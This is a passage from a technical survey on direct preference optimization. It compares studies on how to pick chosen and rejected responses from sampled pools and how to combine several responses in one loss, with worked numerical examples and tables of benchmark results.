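Xiao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what happens to a single pair as the pool grows. They used the official instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, along with base versions of both that they fine-tuned on conversations. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model, and trained each model with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

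Larger pools did not consistently raise win rates. As the pool grew, the Llama base model's win rate fluctuated, the Mistral base model's declined, and the Mistral instruct model's rose slightly before declining. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.23% with 5 responses, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and, in an extended run, 42.01% with 400.

To find out whether the chosen or the rejected response was responsible, they drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven positions in the reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, and the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These give 21 kinds of pair in which the chosen response has the higher reward. They trained each of the four models separately on each kind of pair, for a total of 84 trained models.

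The pair of μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ did best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the best and worst of five. Pairs with a small difference in reward did badly, and μ + 2σ against μ + σ reached only 34.63%. Even so, no pair left a model worse than before training. A repeat with 400 responses per prompt covered fewer pairs but shows the pattern clearly:

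| Chosen response | Rejected: minimum | μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 28.4% |
| μ + 2σ | 39.4% | 50.7% | 48.4% | 46.8% | 35.2% | – |

When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, placing the rejected response at μ − 2σ, μ − σ or μ gives win rates within a point of each other, which is too close to separate on a test of 805 prompts. The win rate falls steeply only when the rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one or is the worst in the pool. The data therefore support avoiding the worst response more firmly than they support μ − 2σ as a precise target.

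It is less clear why using the lowest-reward response does so much harm. Xiao and colleagues suggest overfitting, since best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds they tracked but not the best model. They also derive that the difference in reward between the best and worst of n responses grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), so a logistic loss on that difference flattens out and the learning signal fades. But DPO ignores the sizes of the rewards, so this derivation can apply only indirectly, if pairs with a wide difference in reward are also easy for the policy to tell apart.

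Another explanation is that the lowest scores may belong to broken responses, such as ones that repeat themselves or stop halfway. A policy can learn to avoid those without learning anything about quality. The shape of the reward distribution points to this explanation. With 200 normally distributed rewards, about five fall below μ − 2σ, so the response at that position would be roughly the fifth-worst and its reward only 0.75σ above the minimum. Yet with the highest-scoring response as chosen, rejecting the response at μ − 2σ instead of the lowest-scoring one raised the win rate from 43.11% to 48.12%. The explanation is a conjecture, but Wan and colleagues also had to guard against unusually low scores. Their method replaces any reward in the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution with the mean before updating its estimates.

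Xiao and colleagues derive a rule from these results. The developer samples n responses, takes the best of all n as chosen, and takes the worst of five drawn at random as rejected, however large n is. The chosen response improves as n grows, while the rejected one stays an ordinary bad response. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as an approximation of μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it lies at μ − 1.16σ on average, and the minimum would average μ − 2σ only in a pool of nearly 30. The difference probably does no harm, because results vary little across the middle of the table.

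Under this rule, all four models improved as n grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, the win rate rose and then levelled off. Scores on four academic tests, including grade-school mathematics, did not fall below those of the original model. But the gain looks smaller against outside results. Pairing the best of 400 responses with a rejected response at μ − 2σ reached 49.1%, less than a point above the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues reported with five responses.

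### How much the rejected response matters

To study the same question, Pan and colleagues collected five responses per prompt from several sources and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst by reward. They then varied one response in the pair while holding the other fixed, and averaged each result over three training runs. On UltraFeedback prompts, the model started from a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%.

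With the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response as the chosen one, changing the rejected response from high to worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations, improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, and worsening the rejected one raised it from 19.2% to 20.9%. Further comparisons separated the chosen response's quality from the difference in quality between the two responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the difference was roughly constant, while a wider difference added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. Per unit of reward, the gain was 2.3 to 4.0 points for the chosen response and 0.3 to 0.9 for the rejected one.

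Their theory gives a reason. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently from a distribution π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

A response that almost never appears among the chosen responses already has a ratio near zero, so making it more common among the rejected ones changes little. The formula gives the result of unlimited training, and practical training stops well short of that. For example, with β = 0.1, the formula multiplies a response's weight by 1,024 if the response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected.

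The rejected response can contribute little when the chosen response is better than the policy's own. In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues fixed the chosen responses at the best tier and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy throughout training. They show that for small β, the DPO gradient is then close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback prompts, DPO reached 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%. When both responses come from the policy, as in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, the chosen response is less useful as an example to imitate.

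Both studies support choosing a response with a high reward. When Xiao and colleagues fixed the rejected response at μ − 2σ, a higher reward for the chosen one generally meant a higher win rate. Both studies also found that a wide range of rejected responses works about equally well. They appear to conflict over the worst response, which gave Pan and colleagues their best result and Xiao and colleagues one of their poorest. But Pan and colleagues took the worst of five, as Xiao and colleagues' rule also does, and their data contain nothing like the worst of 200. Their narrowest pairs were not very narrow either, since the high tier on Open Assistant prompts scored 1.8 reward points below the best on average. The choice of rejected response therefore matters little in small pools when the two responses clearly differ, but it does matter at both extremes that Xiao and colleagues tested.

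If several rejected responses are suitable, a developer can choose one that the policy does not yet clearly rank below the better response. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) scores every pair by multiplying the difference in reward by a logistic weight, which is large when the model does not yet favour the better response. In the worked example, A against F gets 0.7 × 0.310 = 0.217, while A against E gets 0.6 × 0.450 = 0.270, the highest score of all fifteen pairs. A and F differ more in reward, but the policy already separates them, whereas it barely separates A from E. A against D gets 0.220, so D, whose implicit score is too high, is again narrowly passed over.

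These results set a higher baseline for methods that use more than two responses. In the 400-response experiment, training on a single pair per prompt reached 42.0% or 50.7%, depending on which two responses were chosen. A method that uses the whole pool could beat the best-versus-worst pair by several points just because it relies less on the lowest-scoring response. A fair comparison would use a single pair with a sensible rejected response, chosen from the same pool with the same scorer.

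### Ties, length and agreement in two recipes from 2026

Published recipes still favour small pools. For the open Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) sampled four responses per prompt from each model after supervised fine-tuning, at temperature 1.0. A 120-billion-parameter language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10, or for safety from 1 to 5 on safety prompts. They took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, which gave 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

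Ties are common with whole-number scores but rare with a reward model's decimal scores. When several responses tied for the top score, Liu and colleagues drew one at random as the chosen response. When several tied for the bottom score, they drew up to two as rejected responses, so one prompt could yield two pairs. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. The first condition protects the quality of the chosen response, and the results of Pan and colleagues suggest it is the more valuable of the two. The second removes pairs whose order may only reflect noise in the judge's scores. If its rewards were multiplied by ten, the worked example would meet both conditions, since A would score 9 and F would score 2.

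To limit length bias, Liu and colleagues dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. They also told the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning before the answer. The filter takes little compute and removes the worst cases, but it doesn't depend on which answer is longer. If the chosen answer were 20% longer in every pair, all the pairs would pass, and the policy would still learn to favour longer answers.

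A safeguard that takes more compute is to have several evaluators score each response and keep only the responses they agree on. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled four responses per prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct at temperature 0.8. Three copies of a small language model scored each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 points. A response counted as good if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4, as long as the scores did not vary too much. Only 1,871 of 54,236 responses (3.45%) passed.

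Because the filter judges responses one by one, Yao and colleagues trained mainly with KTO, a loss that uses single responses labelled good or bad. Training on the selected responses raised the model's MT-Bench score from 7.41 to 7.50, while the same training on an equally large random sample from the pool lowered it to 7.10. Replacing the evaluator with a model from another family changed more than a quarter of the selected responses but reduced the score only slightly, to 7.45 or 7.46.

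Under strict agreement, only 614 of the 13,559 prompts had both a good and a bad response, and they yielded 742 pairs. DPO on those pairs scored 7.35, better than the 7.08 of a DPO baseline with 10,000 pairs but still below the untrained model. Training took only 0.6 of the 13.8 hours of GPU time, and generating and scoring responses took most of the rest, so the filter saves less computation than you might expect from such a small dataset.

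Agreement among the evaluators does not remove errors they share, and three copies of one model share many errors. The criteria also introduce bias. The model's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness evaluator marked down long derivations. When Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, the filter accepted almost the same share of responses, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

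## How to select a small subset of the pool

A developer who has sampled 32 responses to a prompt can train on more than two of them but fewer than all 32. Each response in the loss needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy, so the compute per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses. The useful gradient information often grows more slowly, because many samples from one model are near-copies of each other, and two near-copies move the parameters in almost the same direction. Adding the second copy about doubles their contribution to the gradient, which a larger coefficient on the first would do without the extra passes.

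Removing near-copies discards information about how often the policy makes each mistake. If 20 of 32 on-policy responses contain the same mistake, the policy probably makes it more than half the time, but a subset with one copy of each mistake doesn't show this.

### Three rules for picking the rejected responses

*AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) compares three selection rules. All three take the highest-reward response as the only chosen one and pick k rejected responses from the rest. The loss is the negative log of the Plackett–Luce probability that the chosen response is the best of the selected set, with an added term for the rewards.

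The simplest rule sorts the pool by reward and rejects the lowest k. It breaks ties in favour of the response least similar to those it has already picked.

The clustering rule also needs an encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector (its embedding) so that texts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. The k-means algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each response to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its responses. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The rule then rejects the lowest-reward response in each cluster.

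The third rule, Opt-Select, looks for the set S of k rejected responses with the lowest value of

cost(S) = Σᵢ wᵢ · min d(i, j) over j in S, with wᵢ = exp(r̄ − rᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between two embeddings and r̄ is the average reward in the pool. The objective is low when every response has a rejected one nearby, and low-reward responses count for more. An integer program can find the exact minimum. A local search needs less computation. It starts from k random responses and swaps one in and one out as long as this lowers the objective. Gupta and colleagues guarantee that the resulting objective value is at most five times the minimum.

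Suppose the encoder places the six responses of the worked example on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, D at 4, C at 5, E at 9 and F at 10. The pool then contains three pairs of similar responses: A and B, C and D, and E and F.

| Rule | Rejected, k = 2 | Cost | Rejected, k = 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest k | E, F | 21.6 | D, E, F | 6.1 |
| Clustering | D, F | 7.4 | B, D, F | 2.9 |
| Opt-Select | D, F | 7.4 | B, D, F | 2.9 |

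With k = 2, the lowest-reward rule selects two similar responses and leaves out D, whose implicit score has risen too far. The other two rules include D. If the loss then uses implicit scores without the reward term, the coefficient is +0.457 for D and +0.168 for F, so most of the downward push falls on D.

With k = 3, both coverage rules select B as a rejected response, although it is the second-best response in the pool, with a reward of 0.8. B also has the highest implicit score, so it gets the largest coefficient of the three, +0.336. Clustering takes one response from every cluster, even when the whole cluster is good. The developer can prevent this by removing responses with above-average rewards before selection, which here leaves D, E and F.

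### What Opt-Select's cost measures

Opt-Select rejects B because it gives every response a positive weight, from 0.70 for A to 1.42 for F in the example. For the set D and F, the distances from A and B contribute 5.2 of the total of 7.4 that the rule minimizes, so the rule mostly favors sets close to the two best responses. When the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst response can weigh at most 2.7 times as much as the best, so the selection depends mostly on distance and little on the rewards.

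The rule is based on the idea that making a rejected response less probable also makes similar responses less probable. If so, rejecting a response close to A or B does harm. One fix is to weight each response by r̄ − r, which is negative for good responses. The best pair is then E and F, the same as under the lowest-reward rule. Another fix is to count only responses with below-average rewards, in which case D and F are again the best pair. The choice between D and E therefore depends on how the rule treats good responses, which the argument for Opt-Select doesn't settle. The code that Gupta and colleagues published leaves the top response out of the sum but keeps B, which accounts for almost half of the total when D and F are rejected.

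They also present a theorem that the lowest-cost set allows the highest expected reward. It has three assumptions:

- the policy gives every rejected response a probability of zero;
- any other response has a probability of at most L times its distance to the nearest rejected one, where L is a constant;
- the highest-reward response is exempt from this limit.

Under the third assumption, the policy may put all its probability on A, for an expected reward of 0.9, whether the developer rejects D and F, E and F, or any other set. Every set reaches the same maximum, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the one with the lowest cost.

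The second assumption is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance. With L = 0.1, rejecting D would cap the probability of C, at distance 1, at 10% and that of B, at distance 3, at 30%. There is no general reason to expect the condition to hold for text embeddings, because an encoder represents mainly meaning, while a language model's probabilities depend on exact wording. If one word in every sentence of a good answer is misspelled, the embedding barely moves, but the probability falls by many orders of magnitude. The condition would then force the probability of the correctly spelled answer close to zero too.

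The condition can also hold without placing any real limit on complete responses. A response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, far below any cap that a realistic L would set. Gupta and colleagues call the condition mild but acknowledge that L is rarely known. They also concede that a similar guarantee for clustering, which requires k compact clusters, may rest on assumptions too strong to hold in practice.

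A weaker and more plausible claim is that a gradient step that lowers one response's probability often lowers the probability of similar responses, because the same parameters determine both. That would be a reason to choose rejected responses that differ from one another, but not to use this particular cost function.

### How the three rules performed

To test the rules, Gupta and colleagues sampled 32 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt, at temperature 0.8, and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The paper does not state k for these runs. They evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts on which a judge compares each answer with a baseline model's.

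| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Best-versus-worst pair (SimPO) | 47.6% | 44.7% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Lowest k | 50.8% | 50.5% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Clustering | 52.4% | 52.1% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 51.2% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

The last three rows are the fairest comparison, because they differ mainly in which responses each rule rejected. Clustering beat the lowest-reward rule by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. Opt-Select, the rule with the optimality theorem, came second to clustering on both benchmarks but scored lowest of the three on MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, Arena-Hard has 500, and each rule has only one reported score per benchmark. The AlpacaEval 2 differences could therefore be due to chance,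 though the Arena-Hard result is more suggestive of a real difference.

The 3.2-point gain of the lowest-reward rule over the single pair is harder to interpret, because the number of responses and the loss changed together. The baseline is also weak, because the worst of 32 responses is a poor choice of rejected response. Xiao and colleagues reached 50.7% with a better-chosen pair from a larger pool. Their reward model and loss were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a single pair with a sensible rejected response might have closed much of the gap. Tuning may also have contributed, since the AlpacaEval 2 scores of Gupta and colleagues' selection rules improved steadily when they raised one constant in the training setup from 1 to 3.

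The most useful missing baseline is a random set of k rejected responses. A random draw from 32 responses would usually cover several clusters, and it would preserve how often each kind of response occurs, which clustering discards. Without this baseline, it is unclear whether clustering helps because it deliberately covers the pool or because it avoids filling the rejected set with the lowest-reward responses.

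Gupta and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 and found that performance fell less with the two coverage rules than with the others as the temperature rose. They probably varied the temperature at which the trained models answered the test prompts, because at temperature 0 all 32 responses to a prompt would be identical, leaving nothing to select. If so, a developer can learn little from the result about how to sample a pool.

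### Selecting by gradient instead of by text

Near-copies are wasteful because their gradients are similar, and distance between embeddings is a proxy for that similarity. A developer can also compare the gradients directly. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ranking pre-training documents individually and taking the top k can fill the set with gradients that are useful individually but redundant together, because they point in almost the same direction.

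The usual remedy is to score the set as a whole. *SPICE* (2026), which selects examples for instruction training, uses

F(S) = log det(I + α · Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, the sum runs over the set S, and α is a positive constant. The sum is an empirical version of the Fisher information matrix, which covers every direction in parameter space. Its determinant is large when the gradients cover many directions and small when they repeat a few.

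Suppose, with α = 1, that E and F both have the gradient (3, 0), while D has the gradient (0, 2). Ranking by gradient length selects E and F, for which the determinant is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. For D and F, it is (1 + 4) · (1 + 9) = 50. The log-determinant is therefore higher for D and F, even though D has the shortest gradient.

Finding the best set exactly takes too much computation for large pools, but a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the example with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee holds because the score has diminishing returns, meaning that an example adds less as the set grows.

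Surana, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MASS-DPO*, apply this idea to the rejected responses of a single prompt. They derive the Fisher information for the Plackett–Luce model, in which one chosen response competes with several rejected ones. For a single choice from a set, a standard calculation gives

I = Σᵢ pᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ

where gᵢ is now the gradient of response i's score, pᵢ is the probability that the model picks response i as the best, and ḡ is the average gradient weighted by those probabilities. A response contributes much if the current policy gives it a real chance of winning and its gradient differs from the average. A rejected response that the policy already ranks far below the others has a tiny pᵢ and adds almost nothing. The same holds for a near-copy of a response that is already in the set, because it brings no new direction. This form of Fisher information thus combines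 diversity with a measure of difficulty.

Surana and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than that of existing methods across three model families, with substantially fewer rejected responses. All four of their benchmarks are recommendation or multiple-choice tests. Reported accuracies include 54.0% on MovieLens (film ratings), 71.3% on MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and 73.6% on QASC (school science questions). In such tasks, the rejected responses are typically the other items on a list or the wrong options of a question. The responses are short, and the data determine which one is right. Open-ended answers run to hundreds of tokens and several may be good, so the results don't show that the method would help with a pool of sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

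Response length matters because gradients take a lot of computation. Computing one exactly requires a forward and a backward pass, which is most of the computation needed to train on the response. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient has 8 billion entries, and a full Fisher matrix would have that number squared. *SPICE* offers a variant that scales linearly with the number of parameters. For long responses, selection by gradient saves computation only if the developer approximates the gradients with little computation or reuses the selected set over several epochs. If the set is reused, the gradients used for selection gradually go out of date as the policy changes.

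The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities is a signal that takes less compute, since it needs no backward pass. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) connects entropy with Fisher information and argues that penalising all wrong answers equally wastes updates on those with little information. It studies reinforcement learning on prompts where every sampled answer is wrong, and it weights the answers instead of discarding any. Entropy is computed for each response separately, so it can't detect duplicates.

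### Diverse wrong images

The best comparison of selected and random candidates comes from models that read both images and text. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MISP-DPO, which keeps the response fixed and varies the image. Training raises the response's implicit score with the right image above its score with each of several wrong images, so that the model learns to use the image instead of guessing from the question.

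Their method picks the wrong images in four steps:

1. The CLIP encoder, which places images and texts in a shared space, embeds the prompt together with each candidate image. Subtracting the result from that for the right image gives a vector of differences.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, learns to reconstruct these vectors. Its features are meant to capture separate kinds of difference, such as object, colour or layout.
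3. Each image gets a score that is higher when its difference vector is hard to reconstruct and when its features are strongly active.
4. A greedy algorithm adds one image at a time, choosing the one with the best sum of this score and its distance from the images already selected.

Importance sampling, named in the title, estimates a sum over a large pool from a small sample. A candidate that the sampler draws twice as often as another gets half the weight, so that on average the estimate matches the full sum. Li and colleagues divide each image's term in the gradient by such a sampling probability. However, their greedy algorithm doesn't draw at random. Given the same pool and scores, it always returns the same images, and the others have no chance of selection, so no weight can correct for their absence. It is safer to regard the method as a diverse selection with extra weights than as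 an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the full pool.

Li and colleagues trained three models on about 5,000 examples, with three wrong images each. They also trained versions with three random images from the same collection. The clearest results are the shares of answers with invented content on MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 questions about images:

| Model | Before training | DPO on text only | Three random images | Three selected images |
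|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 16.7% | 13.5% |

Selected images beat random ones on all three models, but by only three to five answers each. Random images did not reliably improve on ordinary text-only DPO, and they did clearly worse for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so adding more rejected candidates doesn't always help. In further tests, three selected images worked better than one or two. On one benchmark, five worked worse than three, which Li and colleagues attribute to redundant or low-quality images.

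They also tried the three images most similar to the right one, which might be expected to be the hardest to tell apart from it. The rate of invented content was 12.5% for the larger Qwen model and 19.8% for the smaller one, against 11.5% and 13.5% for the diverse selection. The two methods differ by only one answer on the larger model and six on the smaller, so this is modest evidence for diversity over similarity. The result may not carry over to text, because the rejected images were certain to be wrong, while a rejected text response may be perfectly good.

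### Concentrating on the hardest rejected responses

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice in *HPS* (Hard Preference Sampling). Their method treats every response except the best as rejected and concentrates on the rejected responses with the highest rewards. They argue that if the model can tell the best response from its closest rival, it can also tell it from the rest. They are mainly concerned with harmful answers. A loss based on a complete ranking teaches the model to prefer a mildly harmful answer to a very harmful one, although it should avoid both.

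At each step, the method draws one rejected response with probability proportional to exp(γ · reward). In the worked example, γ = 5 selects B 58% of the time, C 21%, D 13%, E 5% and F 3%. With γ = −5, the order reverses and F is drawn half the time. Zou and colleagues prove that as γ grows without limit, the loss depends only on the rejected response with the highest reward. In their experiments, however, γ rose from −5 to 5 during training, so the model spent about half its training mostly on easy comparisons. The results therefore support moving from easy to hard comparisons, not using hard ones throughout.

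In a hard comparison, the scorer may have ranked the two responses in the wrong order. If, as before, 60% of the variance in rewards reflects real quality, then under the normal model B is actually better than A about 36% of the time, D about 8%, and F about 1%. At γ = 5, the method would choose the least reliable comparison in more than half of all draws. This fits the earlier finding by Xiao and colleagues that pairs with a small difference in reward trained the weakest models.

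Zou and colleagues generated 100 responses per prompt for two datasets of human preferences on helpfulness and safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained a Llama-3-8B model. On HH-RLHF, the trained model's answers had an average reward of 0.430 according to a separate reward model, against 0.431 for DPO on pairs. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the preferred answers, was 0.232 against 0.230. The reward margin differed much more, at 2.72 against 0.35. But this margin is the difference between the policy's log-probability ratios for the preferred and the rejected answer, which the loss increases directly. A larger margin therefore shows that the model separates given answers more strongly, but isn't evidence that it writes better ones. Increasing the pool from 5 to 100 responses also raised the margin without clearly changing reward or BLEU.

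Hard sampling did better in other evaluations. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, its answers on HH-RLHF beat those from DPO in 58.7% of comparisons, lost in 13.6% and tied in the rest. Twenty human raters scored answers to 30 prompts, giving hard sampling an average of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. Zou and colleagues build their DPO pairs from the most and least preferred responses, so with 100 responses per prompt their baseline has the same weakness as the one in *AMPO*. Some of the advantage may come from using the worst response less often, which any moderate choice of rejected response would also achieve.

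"Hard" can also refer to the policy instead of the reward. D is hard only in this sense, so it is a reliable comparison that the policy gets wrong. B is hard in both senses, and the order of its rewards is doubtful. To get difficult comparisons with fewer errors, a developer can require a minimum difference in reward and then favour the rejected responses with the highest implicit scores. This takes one forward pass per candidate through both the policy and the reference model, but no backward pass.

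### When each rule is worth its cost

The three selection rules in *AMPO* save compute during training but not when building the pool, because they all need a reward for every response. Selecting eight of 32 responses cuts the number of training passes by three quarters, but the developer must still generate and score all 32. Selection is less necessary when memory-saving methods allow large groups in a single step, although each extra response still takes time.

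When judgments are the main expense, the developer has to select responses before anyone scores them. *ActiveDPO* (2025) chooses which pairs to send to human annotators based on how uncertain the current implicit scores are. This favours responses unlike those that people have already judged. The method is less useful when a reward model can score the pool cheaply.

Choosing the k lowest-scoring responses as the rejected ones requires no computation beyond the scoring, and is a reasonable default for pools of about five, where the rejected responses are unlikely to be all alike. In larger pools, the lowest scores may belong to several copies of one broken response, so clustering is worth trying. Clustering needs one encoder pass per response, or 1.9 million passes for 60,000 prompts with 32 responses each, which is little computation compared with generating the responses. Opt-Select uses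 the same embeddings and adds a quick search, but it lacks a sound justification and its results are no better than those of clustering.

Selection by gradient suits short candidates in long lists, as in recommendation, where each gradient takes little compute and there are many near-copies to remove. Sampling the hardest rejected responses adds hardly any time. Zou and colleagues needed 64.4 GPU hours, compared with 62.8 for DPO on pairs and 168.4 for a loss over full rankings. The main drawback of this method is that some of the responses it picks may not actually be wrong. It makes most sense where a rule or a careful reviewer can confirm the error, such as one false step in a mathematical solution or one dangerous instruction in an otherwise helpful answer.

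## How to combine several chosen and rejected responses in one loss

The simplest losses for more than two responses need only a split of the responses into a chosen set P and a rejected set N. They ignore the sizes of the rewards and any order within each set. The developer has to decide how to split the responses, and then how to combine all their implicit scores into a single loss.

### Where to split the pool

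In their paper on Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), Gupta and colleagues label a response as chosen if its reward is above the average for the prompt, and as rejected otherwise. They skip prompts where every response gets the same reward, because no response is above the average. In the worked example the average is 0.55, so A, B and C are chosen and D, E and F are rejected.

This rule uses every response but ignores how far apart their rewards are. C, with a reward of 0.6, is chosen and D, with 0.5, is rejected, and the loss separates them as strongly as it separates A from F. If 60% of the variance in rewards reflects real quality, as assumed earlier, D is the better response about 36% of the time.

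The average is also sensitive to outliers. If F were a broken response with a reward of −2, the average would fall to 0.18, and D and E would both count as chosen. Because the threshold is the pool's own average, some responses count as chosen even when all six are bad, and training then raises their probability.

A developer can leave a gap between the sets by taking the top k and bottom k responses. For their on-policy experiments, Gupta and colleagues take the top two and bottom two of five. Leng and colleagues use the top eight and bottom eight for their smaller models, and discard prompts on which the scores at the boundary overlap. In the example, setting k = 2 compares A and B with E and F, and raises the smallest difference in reward between the sets from 0.1 to 0.5. But this leaves out D, the response whose implicit score most needs correcting.

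When a program can check the answers, correctness can serve as an absolute line between chosen and rejected responses. In their online experiments, Leng and colleagues sample eight responses to each mathematics problem and split them by whether the final answer is correct. This avoids rewarding the best response when all are wrong, but a lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation, and prompts with only right or only wrong answers drop out. The two sets can also differ greatly in size. With one right answer and seven wrong ones, a loss that averages over each set gives the right answer the whole upward push and each wrong answer, on average, a seventh of the downward push.

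### Four losses

The four losses below reduce to DPO when there is one chosen and one rejected response. They depend only on differences between implicit scores, so the prompt-dependent term cancels, as it does in DPO. In the formulas, i indexes the chosen responses and j indexes the rejected ones.

**All-Pairs** averages the DPO loss over every pair of a chosen and a rejected response:

L = (1 / |P||N|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

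coefficient of chosen i = −(1 / |P||N|) · Σⱼ σ(uⱼ − uᵢ)

Each rejected response's coefficient is the corresponding positive sum over the chosen responses. The chosen response A scores 0.2 below the rejected response D, and 0.2 and 0.8 above the rejected responses E and F, so A's coefficient is −(0.550 + 0.450 + 0.310) / 9 = −0.146.

**Margin** compares the average implicit score of the chosen set with that of the rejected set:

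L = −log σ(ū_P − ū_N)

coefficient of chosen i = −σ(ū_N − ū_P) / |P|

The averages are 0.2 and −0.067. Since σ(−0.267) = 0.434, every chosen response gets −0.145 and every rejected one +0.145, whatever its own score.

**Softmax** compares each chosen response with all the rejected ones at once:

L = (1 / |P|) · Σᵢ −log σ(uᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ))

coefficient of chosen i = −σ(log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ) − uᵢ) / |P|

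The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It exceeds the highest rejected score by at most log |N|, so high-scoring rejected responses dominate it. Here it equals 1.11, which gives A a coefficient of −σ(0.91) / 3 = −0.238. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced this loss as S-DPO in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, using one chosen item and several rejected ones. Leng and colleagues extend it by averaging over the chosen responses.

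**MPO** gives every response a weight exp(u) and maximises the chosen set's share of the total weight:

L = −log ρ, with ρ = Σᵢ exp(uᵢ) / (Σᵢ exp(uᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(uⱼ))

coefficient of chosen i = −(1 − ρ) · sᵢ / ρ

coefficient of rejected j = +sⱼ

Here s is one response's share of the total weight. The chosen set has 55.4% of the weight and A alone has 17.9%, so A's coefficient is −0.446 · 0.179 / 0.554 = −0.144.

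| Response | Implicit score u | All-Pairs | Margin | Softmax | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.2 | −0.146 | −0.145 | −0.238 | −0.144 |
| B (chosen) | 0.5 | −0.122 | −0.145 | −0.216 | −0.195 |
| C (chosen) | −0.1 | −0.169 | −0.145 | −0.257 | −0.107 |
| D (rejected) | 0.4 | +0.183 | +0.145 | +0.349 | +0.219 |
| E (rejected) | 0.0 | +0.150 | +0.145 | +0.234 | +0.147 |
| F (rejected) | −0.6 | +0.104 | +0.145 | +0.128 | +0.081 |

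All four losses push D down, unlike best-versus-worst DPO. D receives a third of the downward push under Margin, 42% under All-Pairs and 49% under both Softmax and MPO. Chen and colleagues regard this extra weight on high-scoring rejected responses as the main advantage of their loss, because the loss finds the hard comparisons without a separate selection step.

The Softmax coefficients are larger overall because the loss compares each chosen response with three rejected ones at once. Before training, the chosen response has a one in four chance of ranking above all three, compared with one in two for a single pair. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel differences in overall scale, so the relative sizes of the coefficients within each column matter more than their overall scale.

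### Pushing up the laggard or the leader

The losses differ most in how they treat the chosen responses. All-Pairs and Softmax both push hardest on C, the chosen response with the lowest implicit score. In All-Pairs, each term σ(uⱼ − uᵢ) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the wrong order, which is highest for chosen responses that score below the rejected ones.

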